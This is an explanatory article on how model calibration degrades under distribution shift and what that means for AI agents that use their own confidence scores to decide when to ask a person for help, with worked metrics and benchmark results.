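# Model calibration under distribution shift, and what its failure means for AI agents that decide for themselves when to ask for help

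## What is calibration, and how does a confidence score decide when a system asks for help?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same test applies to a neural network that labels photographs or a language model that answers questions. Developers usually check calibration on data similar to the training data, but it often fails on the other kinds of input a model receives in use. This difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. It matters especially for AI agents because they take actions as well as give answers, and some use a measure of their own confidence to decide whether to act or ask a person for help.

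*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives an example of the choice between acting and asking. A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can pick one or ask which the person meant. The wrong pick might wreck the microwave or start a fire, while asking takes a few seconds of the person's time. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one, and the robot asks whenever more than one step remains plausible. Suppose the plastic bowl gets a score of 0.9. Whether the robot should go ahead depends on how often choices scored 0.9 are right, and on how much worse a fire is than an interruption.

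Software agents face the same choice with every tool call and every committed change, because they could stop for guidance instead (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026, *Act or Escalate?*). OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask where appropriate. Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that hears "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Self-triggered escalation is an agent's decision, based on its own confidence, to stop and hand a choice to a person. It is already routine in programming. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

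Models differ a great deal in how readily they ask for help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same office tasks, with a piece of necessary information missing, and a tool for asking the user about it. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

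### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every confidence level p that it uses, where c is the confidence it reports and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A model is calibrated at 90% confidence if 90 of every 100 predictions it makes at that confidence are right. If conditions change and the model still reports 90% confidence but gets only 60 of the next 100 predictions right, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. The scores are the same as before, so detecting the gap requires checking the predictions against the correct answers.

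The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. In the example all the predictions sit in one bin, so the ECE is 0 before the shift and 0.30 after it. If the model also made 100 predictions at 60% confidence and got 60 of those right, the second bin would contribute nothing and the ECE would drop to 0.15.

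Binning can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. Suppose one bin holds 50 predictions at 82% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 50 at 98%, of which 42 are right. The model is 14 points underconfident on the first group and 14 points overconfident on the second, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the number of bins and how they are drawn can change which method ranks best. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight, but a gap of 30 points deserves attention.

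The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases. Lower is better. Before the shift, each of the 90 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 10 wrong ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09. After the shift, with 60 right and 40 wrong, the average is 0.33. If the model had lowered its confidence to 60% to match its new accuracy, the score would have been 0.24. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 0.09 of the score, the square of the 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy. The other 0.24 arises because the task has become harder for this model and the model gives hard and easy cases the same confidence.

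The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster can get a perfect ECE with forecasts that carry no information about individual cases.

### Why calibration is not enough

If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and attaches a confidence of 75% to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence score is useless for deciding when to ask for help, because correct and incorrect answers get the same score. An agent that acts only when its confidence is above a threshold would act on every question if the threshold were below 75%, and on none if it were higher.

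This model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5, the constant model's score, means chance.

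A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it reports 99% confidence on each of its 75 right answers and 97% on each of its 25 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, and anyone with enough labelled examples could set the threshold at 98% and catch every error. But an operator who reads the scores as probabilities and decides that 90% is safe enough will let all 25 errors through. Discrimination makes a useful threshold possible. If the scores are also calibrated, the operator can choose that threshold without first collecting errors to fit it on.

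In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. If it answers 60 of 100 cases and gets 3 of the 60 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its error rate on the answered cases is 5%. A stricter threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces the error rate if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

### Four ways for conditions to change

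All of these quantities describe a model on a particular dataset. Inputs from a different distribution than the training or calibration data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). They can differ from that data in several ways, some more damaging than others.

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the rule that connects them to the right answers. Ovadia and colleagues produced it by blurring and otherwise corrupting photographs without changing their correct labels. If a model had learned the correct rule for every possible input, covariate shift would not hurt its calibration. But real models learn the rule only roughly, and mostly for inputs similar to their training examples.

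Under label shift, the frequency of each class changes, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier, calibrated in a clinic where half the patients had pneumonia, reports a 90% chance of pneumonia for one kind of image, or odds of 9:1. In a new clinic where only one patient in ten has pneumonia, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so the correct odds for the same image fall to 1:1. The classifier still reports 90% when the correct probability is 50%, even though no image looks unusual.

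Concept shift is a change in the rule that determines the correct output for a given input. For example, a bank tightens its lending policy, and its staff now reject an application they would have approved last year. If the applications stay the same, so do the model's confidence scores, because the model computes them from the applications. No method that uses only inputs can detect this kind of shift, so someone has to supply the new decisions.

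Finally, an input may belong to none of the model's classes. Ovadia and colleagues took networks trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles and tested them on pictures of house numbers. No answer is right in this case, so the best possible output is low confidence spread over all ten categories. An ordinary classifier cannot express "none of these" because its probabilities must add up to one over the classes it has.

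These shifts often occur together in deployment. A household robot that moves to a new kitchen will encounter unfamiliar lighting, a different ratio of metal to plastic bowls, an owner with different rules about what goes in the microwave, and perhaps an appliance it has no category for.

### From a confidence score to a decision to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set out the decision rule in its simplest form. Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right. Acting costs nothing if the action is right and c_w if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. Asking costs c_l, the person's time, whatever the answer turns out to be. The agent should act only if

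(1 − p) × c_w < c_l, which is the same as p > 1 − c_l / c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. The agent asks for help when its confidence is below the threshold and acts alone when it is above. The threshold is 0.75 if an error is four times as bad as asking a question, 0.9 if it is ten times as bad, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times as bad. The kitchen robot, with its score of 0.9, should ask if choosing the wrong bowl could start a fire, but might reasonably go ahead if the worst outcome were a second trip to the counter.

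The p in this rule is the true probability of being right, but the agent has only a confidence score, and the proof that the threshold minimises expected loss assumes that the two are equal. Suppose an error is five times as bad as asking a question, which puts the threshold at 0.8. A model that reports 90% confidence will act, but if its true accuracy has fallen to 60%, acting is on average twice as bad as asking.

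*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) adds that p is a property of the agent, not of the problem. In the paper's simulated benchmark, a robot's force-sensor readings are enough to diagnose almost perfectly why an object slipped from its grip. An agent that can't use those readings should still ask for help, even if a better agent could easily diagnose the slip.

They also drop the assumption that the person always knows the answer. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds another 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If the person were always correct, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 0.7. With this fallible person, the threshold falls to about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty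 is 5.4 units if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because its expected penalty is 4.8 if it asks and 3.0 if it acts. Reducing the penalty for a question to 1 unit raises the threshold to 0.82, and increasing it to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.24. At 10 units, asking is never worthwhile.

Errors also differ in kind. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) considers a factory robot that is told "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workspace stocked with three types of bolt. The instruction might be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it. Derner assigns a penalty to each combination and derives thresholds from these penalties. Executing an ambiguous instruction has a penalty of 5 and asking about a clear one has a penalty of 1, so if the instruction must be either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it when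 the probability of "clear" exceeds 5/6, about 0.83. Executing an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 20 and asking about it has a penalty of 2, so if the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19, about 0.95. Derner says that such penalties express the operator's preferences and are not estimates. The rule takes them as given, and choosing them is much of the difficulty of using it in practice.

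It also treats a question as equally useful whenever the agent asks it. Gulati and colleagues tested this by giving agents the missing information at different points in a task. On one benchmark, when the missing information was the goal of the task, agents that received it after 10% of the work had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance was 0.39 for agents that received it after 70% of the work, and 0.40 for agents that never received it. The late answer didn't help because the agents had already built on the wrong assumption.

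An operator can also skip the derivation and fit the threshold to data. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach: on a validation set, try many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest value of

c_err × (error rate on executed cases) × coverage + c_def × (1 − coverage)

where c_err is the cost of an error and c_def the cost of deferral, that is, of passing the case to a person or another expert. The fitted threshold, which here applies to an uncertainty score and not to confidence, moved from accepting every prediction when errors were cheap to deferring most of them when an error cost twenty times as much as a deferral. This route does not require calibrated scores, only scores that rank errors reasonably well. It does require validation data that resemble the cases the robot will meet, so distribution shift threatens it as well.

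### Where the confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the classifier's output layer, which produces one raw score per class. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, which gives each class a probability. Softmax confidence is the highest of these probabilities. For example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a confidence of about 94%.

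A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. When the networks disagree, the average is less confident than the individual predictions. Developers hope that the networks will disagree most on unfamiliar inputs.

Bayesian approximations replace the network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over many possible sets and average the predictions across it. The exact calculation requires too much computation for large networks, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, while variational inference approximates the distribution over weights with a simpler one.

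Verbalized confidence is the estimate a language model outputs, in words or numbers, when asked how likely its answer is to be right. It requires no access to the model's internals, so it is useful for commercial models that do not provide their token probabilities.

Another option for such models is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Derner's robot gate draws ten samples, and the vote is often unanimous. Calibration can assign only one probability to all unanimous votes, and if that probability is below the threshold set by the cost table, the robot never acts. In two of the six model configurations that Derner tested, a gate that used only the vote never executed a clear instruction. Combining the vote with the model's own graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem on every test set.

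## Why do models stay confident on inputs unlike their training data?

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between a classifier's raw scores. Training makes those gaps large on the training examples but doesn't directly limit them elsewhere. The gaps can grow without limit far outside the range of the training data. More often, the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same internal features as a familiar class, so its later layers score both the same way.

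### Scores that keep growing

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the gaps between raw scores grow without limit in ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any input, some units pass on their numbers and the rest output zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so each raw score changes linearly with the input. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and the outermost regions extend to infinity.

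Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the scaled input cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one for good. From then on, the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 2 is

α⟨v₁ − v₂, x⟩ + (a₁ − a₂)

where the v's and a's are constants of that region. The gap grows in proportion to α. With two classes, softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. If the constant term is negligible and the gap starts at 2, doubling the input is enough for 98% confidence and multiplying it by five is enough for 99.995%. The theorem holds for almost every x, as long as no two classes have the same v in that region, and an ordinary trained network will almost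 always meet this condition.

Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, networks trained on four datasets still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images more than 95% confidence. The theorem is more relevant to data without a natural maximum. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a similar result for the case where one feature grows and the others stay fixed. A patient's record could contain one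 such extreme value if someone entered a laboratory result in the wrong unit.

Not every architecture becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker et al., 2024) points out that the raw scores computed after such a layer stay bounded. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer bounds the expected output on every input. In the paper's small-scale tests, an ordinary ReLU network continued its local trend in a straight line outside the training data, while the normalised networks levelled off. Transformers, which current language models are built on, contain normalisation layers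 throughout, so the theorem that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident does not carry over to them. But a bounded gap between scores can still be large. A two-class network whose gap levels off at 10 is 99.995% confident however strange the input becomes.

There is also evidence that confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the best constant answer, the one a network would give if it ignored its input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues trace this shift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights less well. These inputs produce smaller features, so the network's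 fixed bias terms determine more of the output.

They also used this tendency by training networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored its input would predict an average reward of −3.5 for each class and so abstain. Networks that drift towards this constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs therefore become cautious without a separate detector for those inputs.

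The drift holds only on average, however, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network. The drift can also be much too small to make the network suitably cautious. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, where an even spread over the ten classes would have given 10%.

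### New inputs with familiar features

Most of a deployed model's unfamiliar inputs are ordinary photographs or sentences about something new, not extreme values. The earlier layers of a classifier turn each input into a list of features, and the last layer computes the raw scores from that list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training rewards a network only for features that separate its training classes. A classifier of cats and dogs can be confident about an airplane that happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

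Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' because the task had never required the network to tell dogs and cats apart. A detector that measured how far each image's features lay from the training classes separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls it feature collapse when a model maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place. Ordinary training encourages this loss of detail. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), earlier work showed that the features of examples in the same class converge towards a single point as training continues, and that unfamiliar inputs are harder to separate from familiar ones when representations are close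 to this state.

Networks can also ignore useful evidence when a simpler feature predicts the class. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied only on the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random didn't change their performance, while swapping the digits reduced it to chance. Such a network would be just as confident about a zero paired with a truck, even though the truck indicates the other class. The images were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias explains overconfidence on natural datasets.

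A related idea is the familiarity hypothesis, which *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) credits to Dietterich and Guyer. It holds that networks recognise unknown objects mainly because familiar features are missing, not because they detect new ones. According to *COSTARR* (2025), this means confidence scores tend to fail on inputs that have unexpected features in addition to familiar ones. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to recognise microwave-safe bowls by their smooth white surface. A white enamelled steel bowl has that surface too, so the robot's confidence would be high, and the thin metal rim that a person would notice might not change it.

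Even with good features, softmax confidence only compares the known classes with one another. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, softmax confidence and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. A language classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. High confidence may have been justified on one of them, which poses the same task. The other pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, so the classifier's labels do not fit.

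### Why the usual corrections inherit the problem

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, which developers fit on held-out data from the old distribution. A temperature of 2 reduces a gap of 4 to 2, which lowers confidence from 98% to 88% for every input with that gap. If the cats in the example above and the dogs that share their features both have a gap of 4, both end up at 88%, even if that figure is correct for the cats and the network is wrong about every dog. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also still holds at any fixed temperature. At a temperature of 2, for example, an input twice as far out has the original gap again.

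A deep ensemble can become less confident on an unfamiliar input because its members' predictions may differ. But the members usually share training data and architecture, so they can learn the same shortcut. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles still relied on the simplest feature, and that separately trained members misclassified the same cases.

Ulmer and Cinà proved that the uncertainty of ReLU network ensembles and of Monte Carlo dropout also settles at a fixed level far from the training data. Far enough out, each member of an ensemble is typically almost certain of one class, so the ensemble's confidence depends on how many members agree. Five members that all agree give an average confidence of 100%, while a three-to-two split gives 60%. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had fewer large areas of constant confidence than an ordinary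 one.

Last-layer Bayesian methods keep the network's features and replace only the final layer's weights with a probability distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed how this helps with two classes. If the gap has mean m and variance s² under that distribution, confidence is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = |m| / √(1 + πs²/8).

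Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and s² in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, and confidence levels off below 100%. The limit depends on the distribution over the weights. It is 96% if the mean is twice the standard deviation, and 69% if it is half. A 96% limit is still overconfident for an input about which the training data provide no information. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding a term whose variance grows with the cube of distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and confidence falls to an even split between the classes.

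These guarantees concern distance and offer little protection when the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If the earlier layers give a dog the same features as a cat, then m and s² are the same for both, and so is the confidence. More training data from the same classes can even make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. When Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training examples reduced the uncertainty about the weights and worsened detection. The extra examples helped determine which weights best separate the three classes, but they contained no information about a fourth.

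### Changing the training or the architecture

Since adjusting the output is not enough, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), mixes noise images into each batch. It searches near each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and penalises that confidence. The table shows the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks, which cannot fall below 10%.

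| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other animals and objects) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

ACET solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images. The theorem also still applied, so multiplying noise by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median multiplier needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

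Later methods train on more useful examples than noise. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) generates artificial inputs in ambiguous areas and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes on them. The network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 7.5%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary training. Outlier exposure does the same with real images from other datasets. When Li and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted images that still belonged to the known classes. An agent trained this way might ask for help more often on strange inputs, but it would also make more mistakes on mildly unusual ones that it could have handled.

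PreLoad, a method from Rashid and colleagues, gives the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The raw score for this class depends on the squares of the features, while the ordinary scores depend on the features themselves. Suppose an ordinary class scores 5g and the extra class 0.1g², where g is the size of the features. At g = 10 the ordinary class scores 50 and the extra class 10, but at g = 100 the ordinary class scores 500 and the extra class 1,000. Because the extra score grows faster, confidence in the ordinary classes provably can't approach 100% far from the data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, PreLoad accepted none of the far-away test inputs, while a standard network accepted nearly all.

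With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, PreLoad still accepted 26% of unfamiliar realistic images, compared with 77% for a standard network. Most of that improvement probably came from the 300,000 outlier images used in training rather than the squared features, because a network with a plain extra class trained on the same outliers accepted 28%. Rashid and colleagues also tested a standard network with the density model from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which measures how common an input's features were in training. It rejected every input far from the training data but accepted 66% of the unfamiliar realistic images. This test left out the original method's training constraint, which targets feature collapse directly by making different inputs keep different features.

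Adding an extra "other" class depends on the outliers in training resembling later ones, and every method needs some assumption about the new inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, so fewer unfamiliar inputs look familiar to them. This improvement is slow when the new classes are similar to the old ones. Li and colleagues measured how much confusion remained by training a classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images using the model's features. A deployed system would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data,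 the classifier's AUROC on the hardest comparison stayed below 0.95.

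## How much do softmax scores, ensembles and Bayesian methods degrade under shift?

All the common confidence scores become less reliable under shift, but by very different amounts. Ovadia and colleagues showed this with a benchmark that later studies still build on, comparing seven methods: plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference that take less compute because they apply only to the last layer.

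The main test used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The networks had not trained on these corruptions. The table shows the upper quartile of the ECE across the 80 versions, so a quarter of them had a higher ECE.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
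| Plain softmax | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Variational inference | 0.187 | not run |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference did about as badly as plain softmax, at 0.292 and 0.275. Temperature scaling worked well on a typical corruption, with a median ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.127 for plain softmax and 0.037 for the ensemble. It fell far behind the ensemble only on the harder corruptions.

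Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium and strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, but took about five times as much compute to train and run as one network.

Ensembles improve calibration more than they improve the predictions. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper-quartile ECE was two thirds lower than plain softmax's, but its upper-quartile Brier score was only 9% lower (0.835 against 0.914). An agent using an ensemble would ask for help more often under heavy corruption, and would need to, because the ensemble would still make most of the errors that corruption causes.

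The results were less favourable for a model that predicted whether people would click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of its inputs with random values to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling then gave a slightly worse median Brier score (0.391) than no correction (0.385). The ensemble had the best median Brier score (0.366), but its upper-quartile ECE (0.141) was no better than plain softmax's (0.135). Variational inference, which had been the most robust method on shifted handwritten digits, did so poorly on the advertising data that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

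They also trained text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new topics. Temperature scaling barely changed uncertainty on those topics.

The result most relevant to deferral comes from a test on bacterial DNA. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize ten classes of bacteria, which they did with about 80% accuracy. The test then mixed in sequences from 60 classes that were not in the training data, so every prediction on those sequences was wrong. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was below 65% even for the best method, the ensemble. Suppose an error is ten times as bad as a question, so that an agent acts alone above 90% confidence. On these predictions, acting alone would be on average more than 3.5 times as bad as asking.

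### Why calibration on familiar data does not carry over

Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean better calibration under shift. Some simple accounting shows why. Call a model's average confidence minus its accuracy its overconfidence. Then

overconfidence after the shift = overconfidence before + fall in accuracy − fall in confidence.

Calibrating a model on familiar data makes its confidence closely match its accuracy on that data, but does little to ensure that the two fall by the same amount under shift. Suppose two models are both 90% confident and 90% accurate on familiar data, and a shift reduces the accuracy of both to 60%. If the first model's confidence falls to 65% and the second's only to 85%, the first is overconfident by 5 percentage points and the second by 25.

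The first term can also be negative, as when a model is 80% confident and 90% accurate on familiar data. If a shift reduces its accuracy to 78% and its confidence to 76%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. Suppose a developer had first used temperature scaling to raise the model's confidence on familiar data to 90%. If the shift again lowered confidence by 4 points, the model would be 8 points overconfident, because the scaling removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift.

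This trade-off appears in real tasks too. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on natural shifts such as new scanners and locations. Training with a combination of two penalties on near-certain predictions halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on two of the tasks, compared with ordinary training. On several tasks, however, methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse on familiar data.

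Another approach lowers confidence as inputs become less familiar. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) mixes a trained model's prediction with a fixed fallback prediction, giving the fallback more weight the further an input's features lie from the training data. It fits this weighting on familiar data alone, using the fact that some familiar inputs are more unusual than others. The paper reports better calibration under shift for classifiers. Like other distance-based methods, TrustMix offers little protection against feature collapse.

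Some evidence suggests that calibration on familiar data can help predict calibration under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 model families. The families that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated on several natural variants of it. This study compared architectures, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had mostly compared ways of estimating confidence with the same architecture. A correction fitted to clean images changes only the initial gap between confidence and accuracy, but a better architecture can also lose less accuracy under shift. An operator might therefore learn something about robustness from comparing different models on familiar data, but much less from seeing that a correction has reduced one model's ECE.

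### Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

Newer models do better on photographs similar to those in their training data. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened more slowly with increasing corruption in Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than in older convolutional networks. Within most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption.

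Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer models with more extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on ImageNet, while three older models tended to be overconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, and an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. This order reversed under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 and the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

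Hekler and colleagues attribute only part of this robustness to the offsetting errors described above, because the newer models' confidence also stayed closer to their accuracy as conditions changed. But correcting the scores could make calibration worse. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the strongest, compared with the uncorrected scores.

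When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on images of skin lesions and then corrupted those images, the ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including the newer ones. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from pretraining on large amounts of similar data. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images, so architecture probably mattered too.

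Results for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, also vary by field. CLIP can classify images given only the names of the categories. In *M-PFT* (2026), CLIP's average ECE was 0.039 on four natural variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and artworks. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.044 on ten other datasets, with the highest value, 0.091, on satellite images.

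Some systems adapt CLIP's text prompt to each test image without labels. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) reports that one such method had an ECE of 0.03 on common objects and 0.34 on satellite images, where it was right 36% of the time. Adding an existing calibration penalty reduced the satellite ECE to 0.17. The 0.091 above came from a different set of classes, so comparing it with these satellite results does not show how much the tuning harmed calibration.

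Pretraining still helps on average. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under natural shifts than classifiers trained from scratch. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the pretraining was responsible. The pretrained classifiers still benefited from further correction.

### Satellite images under cloud

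The most detailed recent evidence of failure comes from geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for reuse in many tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, along with seven networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and one baseline with random features. They kept each network fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features, and added five levels of synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

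On clean images, the geospatial and general-purpose models were about equally well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy across all 16 networks fell from 84% to 34%. Confidence fell much less, so the average ECE rose to 0.400 for the geospatial models and 0.241 for the general-purpose ones.

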